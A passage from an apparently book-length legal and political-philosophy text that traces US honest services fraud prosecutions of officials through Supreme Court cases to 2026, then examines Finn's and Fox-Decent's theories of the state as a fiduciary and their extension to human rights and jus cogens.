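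The auditor in Westminster had a great advantage over a judge working from a file, because he could demand documents and explanations from any councillor or officer. His audit covered eight years of accounts. He found a note ending "Keep on Dodging???" that a housing director had made of a meeting about how to explain the choice of wards.

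## Prosecuting officials for denying the public their honest services, 1941 to 2026

The auditor in Westminster could demand documents from councillors, but he could act on what he found only by sending them a bill. American federal prosecutors can also record telephone calls, search houses and ask a judge for a long prison sentence. From the 1940s they used these powers against state and local officials who had been disloyal to the public, even when the public had lost no money. They relied on the crime now called honest services fraud, a scheme to deprive others of the honest services owed to them. For a time it came close to making any serious breach of an official's fiduciary duty a federal crime. The Supreme Court has since limited it to bribes and kickbacks. Davis has used this history as evidence against fiduciary government.

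### From a levee board to a party boss

The crime grew out of an 1872 law against using the post to defraud people, which Congress aimed at swindlers. In 1952 Congress passed a matching law on wire fraud, which now covers telephone calls and emails.

Abraham Shushan sat on the board that managed New Orleans's levees. In the 1930s he and some associates secretly took a share of the fee that the board paid bond dealers to refinance its debt. They argued that nobody had been defrauded because the refinancing had saved the board money. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in *Shushan v. United States* (1941), writing, "No trustee has more sacred duties than a public official". As in *Keech v. Sandford*, the beneficiary did not have to show a loss, but Shushan's case was criminal and he faced prison.

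Prosecutors made little use of this idea until the 1970s. According to Wikipedia's *Federal prosecution of public corruption in the United States*, they then began to charge state and local officials regularly under several laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Courts accepted that citizens have an "intangible right" to an official's loyal service. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Corruption and the Limits of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2023) explains that the typical case involved either a bribe or an official who gained from an undisclosed conflict of interest.

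In *United States v. Margiotta* (1982), an appeals court applied the crime to Joseph Margiotta, who chaired the Republican Party in Nassau County, on Long Island, but held no public office. The county and one of its towns bought their insurance through an agency he had picked, and the agency passed half its commissions to people he named. Prosecutors alleged that Margiotta owed the public a fiduciary duty because he was effectively running the local government. Two of the three judges agreed, reasoning that a private person could owe that duty if he in fact controlled government business and people in government relied on him because of his special relationship with it. The third, Judge Ralph Winter, accused them of creating "a catch-all political crime which has no use but misuse".

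Margiotta had the power of a fiduciary, but it is hard to find any undertaking by him to serve the public. Under the test that Canada's Supreme Court later used in the care-home case, he would probably not have owed the public a fiduciary duty, because the only people he had promised to serve were Republicans.

### The Court objects and Congress replies

The Supreme Court reviewed a very similar scheme in *McNally v. United States* (1987). The chairman of Kentucky's Democratic Party chose the agency that sold the state its workers' compensation insurance and made it share its commissions. Some of the money went to a company that he and a state cabinet official secretly controlled. Prosecutors alleged that the two men had a duty to disclose their interest to the state.

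The Court threw out the convictions by seven votes to two. It held that the mail fraud law protected only property, and the jury had not been required to find that Kentucky paid too much or got worse insurance. It added that a broader reading would leave federal authorities to decide what state and local officials must disclose and how they should govern. If Congress wanted the law to reach that far, it had to say so more clearly.

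Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that an agent who profits from disloyalty owes the profit to his principal. On that view, most kickbacks belong to the state, and an official who hides one is keeping the state's property. An account of profits rests on the same reasoning, which might have supported many of the older convictions without relying on intangible rights.

Congress replied in 1988 with 18 U.S.C. 1346, which extended fraud to "a scheme or artifice to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services". Congress did not define honest services or specify who owes them to whom. *Honest Services Fraud in the Wake of Skilling v. United States* (Zlatnik, 2011) describes how prosecutors went on to use the section against a wide range of corrupt practices by officials and company executives.

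One of those executives was Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Prosecutors alleged that he had deprived Enron and its shareholders of his honest services by misleading investors about its finances while he collected his salary and bonuses and sold shares. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), he argued that section 1346 was too vague to enforce. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, upheld the section by limiting it to people who breach a fiduciary duty by taking bribes or kickbacks, neither of which Skilling had taken.

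Three justices would have struck the section down as applied to him. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for them, complained that the majority had clarified which breaches count but not who is a fiduciary. Lower courts had disagreed about whether the fiduciary duty came from state law, federal law or general principles of trust. His objection is serious for anyone who wants to make "fiduciary" an element of a crime, because people need to know before they act whether they are fiduciaries.

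*Weyhrauch v. United States*, decided the same day, shows what *Skilling* removed from the law. Bruce Weyhrauch, an Alaska legislator, allegedly sought legal work from an oil services company while voting on an oil tax that affected it, and did not tell his colleagues. A trial judge had found that state law did not require him to. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Skilling*. The federal charges were dismissed, and Weyhrauch pleaded guilty to a state misdemeanour.

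### What a governor may do for a friend

After honest-services fraud was limited to bribes and kickbacks, lawyers began to argue about what an official had to give in return. Robert McDonnell, the Governor of Virginia, and his wife accepted about $175,000 in gifts and loans from Jonnie Williams. Williams sold a dietary supplement called Anatabloc and wanted the state's universities to study it. McDonnell arranged meetings, held an event at the governor's mansion and, at a meeting about the health plan for state employees, took one of the pills and recommended them, according to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Make Bribery Even Easier?*.

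Prosecutors alleged that McDonnell had sold the public's right to his honest services. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Court unanimously vacated his convictions because the judge had let the jury treat almost anything a governor does as an official act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that an official act must be a decision or action on a specific matter involving a formal exercise of governmental power. Arranging a meeting does not qualify by itself, but pressing another official to act can, as can advising him in the expectation that he will act on the advice. The Court left open whether a properly instructed jury could convict McDonnell, but prosecutors dropped the case.

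The New Republic thinks this distinction ignores how offices work, since an employee who hears the governor praise a pill can guess what the governor wants. That is a fair point about the evidence, and a jury could still draw that inference under Roberts's test. The more important change is that a lobbyist can now pay a governor for meetings without either of them committing this crime, unless the governor agrees to do something more. Under trust law, by contrast, a trustee who took a Rolex for introducing a salesman to his co-trustees would have to hand it over.

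In *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the Court also considered Margiotta's test for private citizens. Joseph Percoco, a close aide to New York's Governor, left his post for some months to run the Governor's re-election campaign. While away, he took $35,000 from a property developer who wanted to avoid a state agency's labour requirement. A few days before he was due back in government, Percoco called a senior official at the agency, which soon dropped the requirement. The judge told the jury that a private citizen owes the public honest services if he dominates government business and officials rely on him, and the jury convicted Percoco.

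Justice Samuel Alito wrote that this test was too vague because it might cover any lobbyist or party official with enough influence. The Court accepted that a private person can sometimes owe the duty, for example by agreeing to act as the government's agent. That brings the crime closer to private law, where courts look for an undertaking. It also means that when somebody like Percoco takes money between two government jobs, prosecutors must prove that he was already acting for the government or had agreed to sell what he would do on his return.

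### Traffic jams, bids and thank-you money

Prosecutors who could not prove a bribe tried to treat disloyalty as theft of property. Bridget Kelly was deputy chief of staff to New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie. In 2013, after the mayor of Fort Lee declined to endorse Christie for re-election, she and two allies punished the town by closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge, using a sham traffic study as a pretext. Nobody had bribed them, so prosecutors alleged that they had defrauded the Port Authority, which runs the bridge, of its lanes and its employees' time. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously held that allocating lanes is regulation and that the employees' time was only an incidental cost of it.

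Kelly's conduct would breach almost any version of the proper-purposes rule. Quebec's Premier had to compensate Frank Roncarelli for a similar misuse of a licensing power. But setting an order aside or awarding damages is much milder than prison, and the Court was reluctant to turn every abuse of a public power into a property crime.

*Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) concerned bid-rigging. Louis Ciminelli's construction company paid an adviser with ties to the Governor of New York, and the bidding rules for a $750 million state-funded project in Buffalo were then written to favour the company. Prosecutors argued that the scheme deprived the non-profit running the process of its right to information it needed for its decision. The Court unanimously held that such information is not property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court took a broader view of ordinary property fraud,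 holding that a contractor who lies to win a government contract can be guilty even if he did not mean to cause any economic loss.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Court interpreted a different law, 18 U.S.C. 666, which covers corruption in bodies that receive federal money. The city of Portage, Indiana, bought rubbish trucks for about $1.1 million from a company that later paid the mayor, James Snyder, $13,000. Snyder said the payment was a consulting fee, but prosecutors argued that it was a reward. By six votes to three, the Court held that section 666 covers bribes but not gratuities, which are gifts for something an official has already done. The payment would have been a bribe if Snyder had agreed to it before the city bought the trucks, even though he received it afterwards.

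Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that a broader reading would leave local officials guessing whether they could accept a gift card or a meal. He also thought it odd that Congress would punish a local official's gratuity with up to ten years in prison when the maximum for a federal official is two. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied for the dissenters that the statute covers officials who intend to be "influenced or rewarded", and that "rewarded" plainly describes a gratuity. Her reading fits the text better. Kavanaugh's worry about gift cards is also weaker than it looks, because the official must act "corruptly" and the business involved must be worth at least $5,000.

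### Vague crimes and hidden interests

The justices have agreed on these cases more often than their critics sometimes suggest. They were unanimous in the result in *McDonnell*, *Kelly*, *Percoco* and *Ciminelli*, and 77 former state attorneys general from outside Virginia supported McDonnell (Kang, Boone and colleagues, *Amici Curiae Brief of 77 Former State Attorneys General*). The justices and the former attorneys general both fear that a vague law lets a prosecutor choose a politician and then look for an offence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Percoco* that "to this day, no one knows what 'honest-services fraud' encompasses".

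A 2016 study gives some support to this fear. Researchers told mock jurors that a politician and a donor knew each other's interests and acted accordingly, without any contact. Nearly half were willing to convict the politician of bribery. The New Republic suggests that the public may be better than judges at recognising corruption. But the jurors had been told there was no contact, so it is unclear what agreement they thought the two had made.

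Reformers reply that the honest services law, as the Court reads it, does not cover the most common form of disloyalty. Suppose a county commissioner secretly buys a field and then votes to build a road past it. A trustee may never do this, but because nobody bribed the commissioner, it is not honest services fraud after *Skilling*. A separate federal law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to act on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it does not apply to the President, members of Congress or the commissioner. Only state law could punish him for the vote, and state laws vary a good deal.

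After *Skilling*, the Justice Department asked Congress to extend the law to undisclosed self-dealing, and Doyle (2010) describes two bills that would have done so. Defence lawyers opposed them, and O'Toole (2011) told a House committee that more than twenty federal statutes already covered public corruption. That is a good answer where somebody has paid the official, but a bribery statute doesn't cover a commissioner who takes no bribe but hides a personal financial interest in a decision. The bills failed, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Public Corruption & Honest Services Fraud Legislation* gives the association and its allies much of the credit.

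A clear ban on self-dealing seems possible. Ginsburg had said it would need to settle how large the official's interest must be, how far his act must further it, and what he must disclose and to whom. The reformers proposed punishing an official who acts for his own financial benefit and hides information that another law requires him to disclose. That removes most of the vagueness. It would probably not have covered Weyhrauch, since Alaska did not require him to disclose anything, but it would also have left the states to decide what their own officials must reveal. The remaining federalism objection is that federal prosecutors would be enforcing state ethics rules with federal prison sentences.

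### How many officials are prosecuted

The Justice Department reports national totals for corruption prosecutions to Congress. Convictions ran at roughly a thousand a year through much of the 1990s and 2000s, stayed near that level for a few years after *Skilling*, and were considerably lower by the early 2020s. The figures cover every kind of federal corruption case, including those against border guards who take bribes and people who pay bribes, so they are a poor measure of honest services fraud. If *Skilling* had sharply reduced corruption prosecutions overall, the fall should have come sooner. *McDonnell* may have contributed to the later decline, but so may the FBI's choices about what to investigate.

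Section 666 is the most heavily used of the corruption statutes. Federal prosecutors charged roughly 100 people a year under it from 2013 to 2023, according to official data cited by Michael Madigan's lawyers, Collins, Blatt and colleagues, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. That is a small number for a country with some 19 million state and local officials. These figures don't show how many officials engage in undisclosed self-dealing, because nobody counts conduct that prosecutors no longer charge.

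### Madigan and the ComEd jobs

Madigan was Speaker of the Illinois House of Representatives for more than three decades. ComEd, an electricity company, hired his political associates while the legislature considered bills that affected it, and prosecutors alleged that the jobs were a bribe under section 666. They charged him with honest services fraud over a separate deal. He had allegedly promised to recommend a local politician, who was working for the FBI, to the incoming governor for a seat on a state board in return for client referrals to Madigan and his son.

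A jury convicted Madigan in February 2025, and the judge sentenced him to seven and a half years. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the convictions on 27 April 2026, finding sufficient evidence and no harmful error in the jury instructions (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Says Overwhelming Evidence Backs Madigan Verdict*). In 2023, before *Snyder*, a jury had convicted two of the people accused of bribing him: Anne Pramaggiore, ComEd's former chief executive, and Michael McClain, a lobbyist. The same appeals court ordered a new trial for them in June 2026 because the Supreme Court had since rejected the legal theories behind their convictions (Law360, *7th Circ. Tosses ComEd CEO, Lobbyist's 'Flawed' Convictions*). Madigan's judge had postponed his trial until *Snyder* came out, so his jury received instructions based on the newer law.

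Madigan's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to decide three questions:

- Does an official act "corruptly" if he merely understands that the giver wants to influence him, or must he know that he is doing wrong?
- Can a bribe be for help with future bills that nobody has yet identified?
- Is a promise to recommend someone for a job an official act?

The second question is the hardest. A company that keeps a legislator's friends on its payroll for eight years may be buying his general goodwill, but *McDonnell* requires a specific matter. Yet if a bribe must be tied to a particular bill, a careful company will pay before there is a bill to tie it to. On the third question, Roberts had already said that advice can count if the official expects another official to act on it. That plausibly describes a recommendation from one of the most powerful politicians in the state. Madigan's lawyers also stress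 that neither he nor his family received any money from ComEd, but that would be no defence for a trustee who had used his power to help his friends.

The Justice Department opposed Madigan's petition on 28 October. The Supreme Court's docket for *Michael J. Madigan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists a brief supporting him from McDonnell, Kelly, Percoco and Snyder, who had all won in that court. The justices were due to discuss the petition in private on 4 December 2026, and they usually announce refusals the following Monday. In April they had declined to hear an appeal from Larry Householder, the former Ohio Speaker serving 20 years over a $1.3 billion rescue of two nuclear plants (Salvatore, 2026, *Top Court Won't Hear Former Ohio Speaker's Bribery Appeal*).

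### Prosecutors who answer to a President

When only the government can prosecute a crime, enforcement also depends on whether it wants to. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop bribery and fraud charges against Eric Adams, the Mayor of New York, partly on the grounds that the case was distracting him from helping with immigration enforcement. Several prosecutors resigned rather than comply. In April the judge, Dale Ho, dismissed the case permanently so that nobody could pressure Adams by threatening to revive the charges. He said that everything about the request "smacks of a bargain". The department's Public Integrity Section, which specialises in corruption, had more than 30 lawyers at the start of the year and only a handful by the summer.

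In February 2026 the department still defended the honest services conviction of Edward Mangano, who had taken a bribe worth $100,000 a year as chief executive of Margiotta's old county, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Lieberman, 2026). But President Trump had already pardoned P.G. Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati councillor convicted of bribery and extortion over campaign donations, and The New Republic reports that the department then supported Sittenfeld's request to erase the appeals court ruling against him. The department's positions in the two cases are hard to explain by a single rule.

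Several 2026 bills from Democratic senators each address part of this problem. Jeff Merkley's bill would ban the gratuities that *Snyder* allowed, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley Renews Push to Crack Down on State and Local Corruption* (2026). The Anti-Corruption Bureau Creation Act, which Alex Padilla and Chuck Schumer introduced in July, would let members of the public and state attorneys general sue, according to the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Schumer Introduce Landmark New Legislation to Crack Down on Trump Corruption* (2026).

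On 28 September, Kim (2026), a senator from New Jersey, announced the Honest Services Fraud Improvement Act, which would let citizens sue members of Congress and other officials for honest services fraud. It had not become law by early December. Citizens could sue without a prosecutor's permission, which matters when prosecutors answer to the officials they might charge. But they could sue only over bribes and kickbacks unless Congress also widens the legal definition, and they would have to prove their case without search warrants or wiretaps. Congress also cannot remove the need for standing, which the Supreme Court held in 2021 requires a concrete harm even when a statute grants a right to sue. A voter whose senator took a bribe has usually suffered only the same harm as everybody else.

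## The state as fiduciary without consent, 1989 to 2011

American courts convicted officials of breaching a fiduciary duty to the public without settling where that duty came from. The Australian jurist Paul Finn thought it came from the nature of government. He called the relationship between the state and the people the most fundamental fiduciary relationship in society. Endicott notes that Finn thought it a mistake to believe that "the trusteeship of government is but a metaphor".

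Finn was writing after two scandals. In 1989 an inquiry exposed corruption in Queensland's police and government, and in 1992 a royal commission reported on the Western Australian government's dealings with private business. Solomon (2018), in *Public office as/is a public trust*, writes that Finn advised the royal commission and the Queensland body that reviewed officials' codes of conduct.

Finn started from popular sovereignty. A lecture published by the ACT Law Society summarises his view: all power under Australia's written constitution comes from the people, so whoever holds it must hold it on trust for them. Looking back in *Public Trusts, Public Fiduciaries* (2010), Finn described two legal uses for the idea. Courts could hold officials to enforceable standards of conduct, and they could use trust law to limit how public bodies exercise their powers. He admitted that the second use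 was "much more problematic", and the constitutional lawyer Leslie Zines had thought it a heresy.

Australian courts have held politicians to strict standards of conduct. In 2017 the High Court disqualified a senator, Bob Day, because he had a financial interest in the building that the government leased as his electoral office. A 1975 ruling had read the relevant clause of the constitution as protecting Parliament only from pressure by the executive, which would have let Day keep his seat. Every judge rejected that reading and held that members of Parliament owe the public a duty not to let their own finances conflict with their work. Prosecutors also won a conviction against Eddie Obeid, a former minister in New South Wales, for misconduct in public office, because he had lobbied a public servant over leases without disclosing his own interest in them. After *Skilling*, an American federal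 prosecutor could not have charged that conduct as honest services fraud.

Finn warned in 1992 that calling an official a trustee does not carry "set consequences", and that democratic politics depends partly on compromise and on winning advantages for constituents. His starting point was popular sovereignty, which he described in 2010 as "a powerful fiction". If the people never gave the state its power, a theorist who calls that power a trust needs some other basis for doing so.

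### From power to duty in four steps

Evan Fox-Decent looked for that basis in the power itself. He set out his theory in a 2005 article, *The Fiduciary Nature of State Legal Authority*, and at length in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011). In outline, the argument runs:

1. The state holds discretionary power over people's legal and practical interests. It can tax them, imprison them and decide what they may own.
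2. People are peculiarly vulnerable to this power. They cannot resist it, most of them cannot leave, and private persons may not exercise it for themselves.
3. Nobody may rightfully impose such power on another person, because people are equals and one equal may not dictate terms to another.
4. The state can therefore hold the power rightfully only on behalf of the people subject to it, which makes it their fiduciary.

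The first three steps do not establish the conclusion by themselves, because an anarchist could accept them all and still hold that nobody may have such power. Fox-Decent needs a further premise, that somebody has to have it, and so he calls the state a "public agent of necessity". In private law, an agent of necessity is someone who acts for another in an emergency without having been asked, such as a ship's captain who sells a rotting cargo because he cannot reach its owner. Fox-Decent takes his account of why the state is necessary from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Without a common lawmaker and judge, neighbours who disagree about a boundary can only force their own views on each other, which step 3 forbids. They need a state to live side by side as equals. The argument does not make the mugger with a knife a fiduciary, because people do not need his power for that purpose.

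The comparison with the captain is awkward, however, because an agent of necessity may act without consent only when he cannot get it. In 1921 an English court held a railway company liable for selling a delayed load of tomatoes without asking the owner, when it could have done so. A state can ask its people a great deal, by election or referendum, so treating it as an agent of necessity seems to require it to ask whenever it can.

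### The parent who never asked

Fox-Decent found his model of a duty without consent in Kant's discussion of parents in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). As Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009) explain in *YJIL Symposium*, parents create a person who did not agree to the relationship and cannot survive without support. For Kant, to be a person is to be able to put others under obligation, so even a newborn has a right to its parents' care. They owe that care because they created the child, whether or not they promised anything. They also gain authority over the child, such as choosing its school and sending it to bed, but may use it only for the child's sake.

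Criddle and Fox-Decent extend this to other relationships in which one party administers another's affairs. They argue that the law can recognise such a relationship only if the stronger party is forbidden to exploit its position to set the terms alone.

Parents are a risky example for anyone defending a state's authority over adults. Kant himself wrote in 1793 that a paternal government, which treats its subjects as children, is the greatest despotism imaginable. *Special Agents*, a philosophical work on children's autonomy, observes that the relationship we routinely impose on children would be oppression if we imposed it on adults. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, doubts that even parents are trustees, since it is unclear who grants the trust or selects the trustees.

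Fox-Decent can answer that he does not give the state a parent's powers. He needs the example of parents only to show that one person can owe another fiduciary duties without an agreement between them, which it does. The example is weaker evidence that one person can acquire *authority* over another without agreement, because babies, unlike adults, cannot give or refuse consent.

### Action in everyone's name

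Criddle and Fox-Decent turn the argument into a test in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016). Their "criterion of legitimacy" requires that state action always be "interpretable as action taken in the name of or on behalf of" every person subject to the state's power.

If a court imprisons a burglar against his wishes, the state can still claim to act in his name as well as his victims', because he too depends on laws that protect people's homes. If the legislature gave his house to a minister's brother, nobody could plausibly say it acted on his behalf. That would fail the test even if a large majority of voters approved.

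The burglar's case shows why Fox-Decent cannot use the ordinary idea of loyalty, since a trustee who locked up his beneficiary would ordinarily seem disloyal. Endicott quotes Fox-Decent's answer, that the most basic fiduciary duty is "fidelity to the other-regarding purposes for which fiduciary power is held", and not loyalty to an individual or a particular class. This test can be applied to a state, but it is very different from the self-denial for a particular person's sake that Birks required.

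The word "interpretable" also makes the test easier to pass. Wilbur Ross gave a reason for putting a citizenship question in the census that an honest official could have given, so his decision was interpretable as action for the public, even though the Supreme Court found the reason contrived. Criddle could still condemn the decision because he lists integrity among an agency's duties, but the test alone would not be enough.

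### A tax bill for someone who never agreed

A woman born in Ottawa might receive a tax bill without ever having voted, sworn allegiance or thought of emigrating. Theorists of authority disagree about whether she has a duty to pay it simply because the law says so.

If the state's authority requires consent, its defenders have to show that people have consented. Locke thought that even using a country's roads was a kind of tacit consent. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks most people have never consented and so have no general duty to obey the law, although they may have other moral reasons to do much of what it requires.

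Joseph Raz proposed a different test, known as the service conception, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An authority's directives bind a person if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following them than by relying on her own judgement. The woman in Ottawa has reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals. She cannot work out that share by herself, and it would be little use if everyone tried, so the tax code probably binds her. But under this test, the government's authority can vary from person to person. Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does.

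On Fox-Decent's theory, the state has authority over both the pharmacologist and the taxpayer, even though neither consented, because it holds the same power over them and owes them the same duties. This fits legal practice better than Raz's account does, since courts do not excuse experts from drug laws. Leib and Galoob also consider it an advantage that fiduciary theories rest on features of authority itself instead of the consent of the governed.

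Fox-Decent also has a simple explanation for why Canada may tax the woman and Denmark may not, even if Danish officials would spend the money more wisely. Canada holds the power over her. Raz could say something similar, because only a government that people generally obey can coordinate them. But both answers depend heavily on who happens to be in control.

*Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that theories based on reason, consent or procedure all fail to show that political authority is fundamentally nonhierarchical, unlike the authority of bosses, commanders or parents. A government that acts in everyone's name comes closer to being nonhierarchical. But Fox-Decent's model is the parent, whose authority the paper counts as hierarchical.

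### A right to rule or a limit on rulers

In an ordinary trust the trustee's power comes from the settlor, and fiduciary duties only limit it. Fox-Decent and Criddle want the fiduciary principle both to authorise state power and to limit it. They argue in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2010) that rights restrict a government but do not usually authorise it to act, so something else must. They think the fiduciary principle is the best candidate where people have not consented to coercion.

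Private law supports only half of this. If a neighbour starts running the six-year-old's trust after the trustee dies, a court will hold him to a trustee's duties and make him account for every pound. But it will not accept that he has become the trustee, and it can remove him the next day. His duties follow from the power he took, but they give him no right to keep it. A theorist could use the fiduciary idea only to restrain governments. Rave points out that a fiduciary view of the state need not be a complete theory of political legitimacy. This more modest theory is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the woman in Ottawa must obey.

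Fox-Decent (2006) comes close to conceding the point in his work on the Crown and First Nations. He separates legal authority from political authority. A government has legal authority to the extent that it uses its power as the rule of law requires, which includes meeting any fiduciary duties. Political authority also involves representing people and deciding what their laws should contain. He concludes that the Crown gains some legal authority by meeting its fiduciary duties, but that it is "far from clear" these duties can justify its political authority over peoples who reject its sovereignty.

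The same distinction helps with usurpers. A colonel who overthrows an elected government, but keeps the courts open and taxes fairly, owes the people fiduciary duties because they are now vulnerable to his discretionary power. On Fox-Decent's account, his fair judgments and taxes could have some legal authority. That is sensible, because people under a usurper still need valid marriages and enforceable contracts. It would be much worse if governing well also gave him a right to stay in power.

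Fox-Decent has an argument against letting such a ruler profit from the need for order. Even if First Nations did trade their sovereignty to the Crown for protection from settlers, he thinks the bargain was arguably void. He compares the Crown to a Mafia boss whose men have kidnapped a child without his permission. The boss offers to get the child back if the parents pay the ransom, and takes a share. The parents are better off for paying, but the boss has no right to the money, because he could have ordered his men to release the child. Likewise, the colonel cannot claim to be an agent of necessity if his own soldiers caused the emergency.

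This works less well a century later, when the people who made the threat are dead and millions of others rely on the order that grew out of it. Fox-Decent answers that the Crown's fiduciary duties should recede as Indigenous peoples regain powers of self-government, as the Nisga'a of British Columbia did under an agreement of 1998. So he treats the fiduciary relationship partly as a remedy for missing consent, one that should shrink as consent becomes possible.

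### Consent by presumption

Fox-Decent writes that the Crown must act "as if in fact Aboriginal peoples had entrusted their governance to the Crown". Private law makes a similar presumption when it requires a person who meddles in a trust to behave as if somebody had appointed him. That presumption burdens only the person who took the power. But when theorists use it to justify a state's authority, it also burdens the beneficiary, who must obey someone she never chose. Fox-Decent does not claim to have shown that she consented. He replaces her consent with a duty to treat her properly, and whether that is enough depends on how much one thinks people are entitled to a say as well as to good treatment.

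Canadian courts have given First Nations some protection against state decisions, but not a veto. The Haida had claimed title to their islands off British Columbia for about a century when the province issued a forestry company a licence to cut trees there. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to consult the Haida and try to accommodate them, even though they had not yet proved their title, but did not have to obtain their consent. Fox-Decent describes this as a middle position between uncontrolled discretion and a veto. Australian courts have not clearly recognised a fiduciary relationship between the state and Indigenous peoples, and he cites the Australian scholar Larissa Behrendt, who thinks that Indigenous Australians are at the mercy of the legislature.

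### When the trustee owns the court

Governments can break these duties, and the judges who decide whether they have done so are part of the state. Fox-Decent acknowledges that non-Aboriginal judges have the last word on whether Canada has justified overriding an Aboriginal right, but he does not think this makes the duties meaningless. Under the principle the Supreme Court adopted in *R v Sparrow* (1990), the government must justify a law that infringes such a right, and an infringement it cannot justify is unconstitutional.

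Fox-Decent would go further where no written constitution protects the right. He argues that a command that cannot be publicly justified is mere power, not law. In his view, judges who cannot strike down such a statute may still refuse to give it effect, or at least denounce it, and they become complicit if they enforce it. Judges would need courage to do this, and it would work only if other officials obeyed them. Fox-Decent himself recalls that after the Cherokees won their case in 1832, President Jackson supposedly replied that Chief Justice Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it. The judges in that case did what Fox-Decent asks, but the government still removed the Cherokees.

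Sir Gerard Brennan, a former Chief Justice of Australia, conceded in 2013 that courts often cannot enforce politicians' fiduciary duties, but said that this "does not negate the fiduciary nature of political duty". That would make the unenforceable duties a political trust of the kind that defeated the Banabans' claim. Miller (2026), in *Political Trust, Public Justification, and Judicial Office*, thinks some fiduciary theorists have narrowed the idea of political trust by turning it into law. He has a point about politicians, who often fail in ways that no judge could measure, but it would have done little for the Banabans, who wanted a court to enforce the duty they were owed.

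### Loyalty and domination

Criddle later based the duty of loyalty on republican political theory instead, in *Liberty in Loyalty* (2017). In that theory, a person is unfree if she is subject to domination, meaning that somebody else can use power against her at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave whose master treats her kindly but could stop at any time.

Lawyers had usually explained the duty of loyalty as a way to deter trustees from cheating, but Criddle thinks this does not account for how strict the duty is. The trustee in *Keech v. Sandford* had to give up a lease that the landlord would never have granted to the child, so it is hard to say what the child lost. On Criddle's view, the law protects the child from having his affairs managed by someone free to use them for personal gain, so it takes away the trustee's profit even if he did no harm.

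The republican account gives a firmer answer about the colonel. Each of his taxes and judgments might pass the criterion of legitimacy, but he still dominates his subjects, because they would have no recourse if he changed his mind. The account also sets a higher standard for elected governments. Rulers who sincerely believe they have a duty to be kind can still dominate their subjects. A court protected the child in *Keech*, and a duty that nobody outside the government can enforce would not protect its subjects in the same way. By this standard, Congress could safely give unelected administrators the last word, as Criddle had earlier suggested, only if somebody else could hold them to account.

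## Human rights and international law as fiduciary duties, from 2009

In 2009, Criddle and Fox-Decent began applying their theory to international law, even though there is no government above states to hold them to account. They argued that a state takes on human rights duties simply by governing.

### Rights as the other side of a duty

*The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* explains a human right as a person's claim that the state fulfil a duty it owes them, much as a lender has a claim to be repaid. On this account, the state assumes powers that nobody under them can resist, and so it owes everyone subject to those powers equal security under the rule of law.

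A Danish tourist arrested by police in Ottawa therefore has human rights against Canada, even though she is only visiting and cannot vote there. The theory also covers "statelike actors", which would presumably include a rebel group that runs a town. But it denies that human rights are timeless or that people would have them without a state. On this view, a mugger commits a crime but does not violate his victim's human rights, though the state may violate them if it makes no effort to protect her.

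The duty rules out using a person merely as a means, for example by torturing a prisoner to frighten others. It also rules out domination, such as a prison governor's freedom to torture inmates at will.

### Rules that allow no exceptions

States mostly make international law by signing treaties or by following practices they regard as binding, which lawyers call custom. A few rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, bind every state whether or not it agrees. These rules are known as jus cogens. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void, so two governments could not validly agree to trade in slaves. The convention does not list these rules.

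Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, proposed a test for identifying them. A candidate must first have the form that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought all laws should have. It must be general, public, clear, possible to obey, consistent with similar rules, fairly stable and not retroactive. It must also meet three conditions:

- Integrity: it serves the good of the people, not of the state's officials.
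- Formal moral equality: it treats everyone under the state's power even-handedly.
- Solicitude: it takes account of people's legitimate interests.

Criddle and Fox-Decent acknowledge that most human rights meet all of these conditions, so they need a further test to identify the rules that allow no exceptions. A rule passes this test if respect for it is indispensable either to everyone's fundamental and equal security or to the rule of law for everyone.

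The ban on slavery easily passes the test, since a slave has only the security the owner allows. Criddle and Fox-Decent also argue that a state holds its authority in order to secure a legal order for every person under it, and that each of them must be able to hold rights. A state that supports slavery treats some of these people as unable to hold any rights, so it cannot claim to act for them.

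Freedom of expression is a human right, but a state may limit it. Criddle and Fox-Decent give the example of a law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets. The law restricts what a tobacco company may put on its own product, but it threatens nobody's basic security, and the government can defend it with a public reason that the company's owners could accept as fair. A state cannot give such a reason for torture, because nobody could honestly tell the victim that the state was torturing him on his own behalf.

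The test also changes the usual list of jus cogens rules. Criddle and Fox-Decent would add the ban on public corruption, because a state must treat the nation's wealth as belonging equally to all its people. They would leave out piracy, which some lawyers include, because pirates act for private ends and jus cogens limits what states may do. The case for adding corruption is less convincing. A government that sells court judgments plainly destroys the rule of law, but a customs officer who takes a $20 bribe hardly does, and the word "indispensable" gives little guidance on how much corruption the rule should cover.

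### Natural law in disguise

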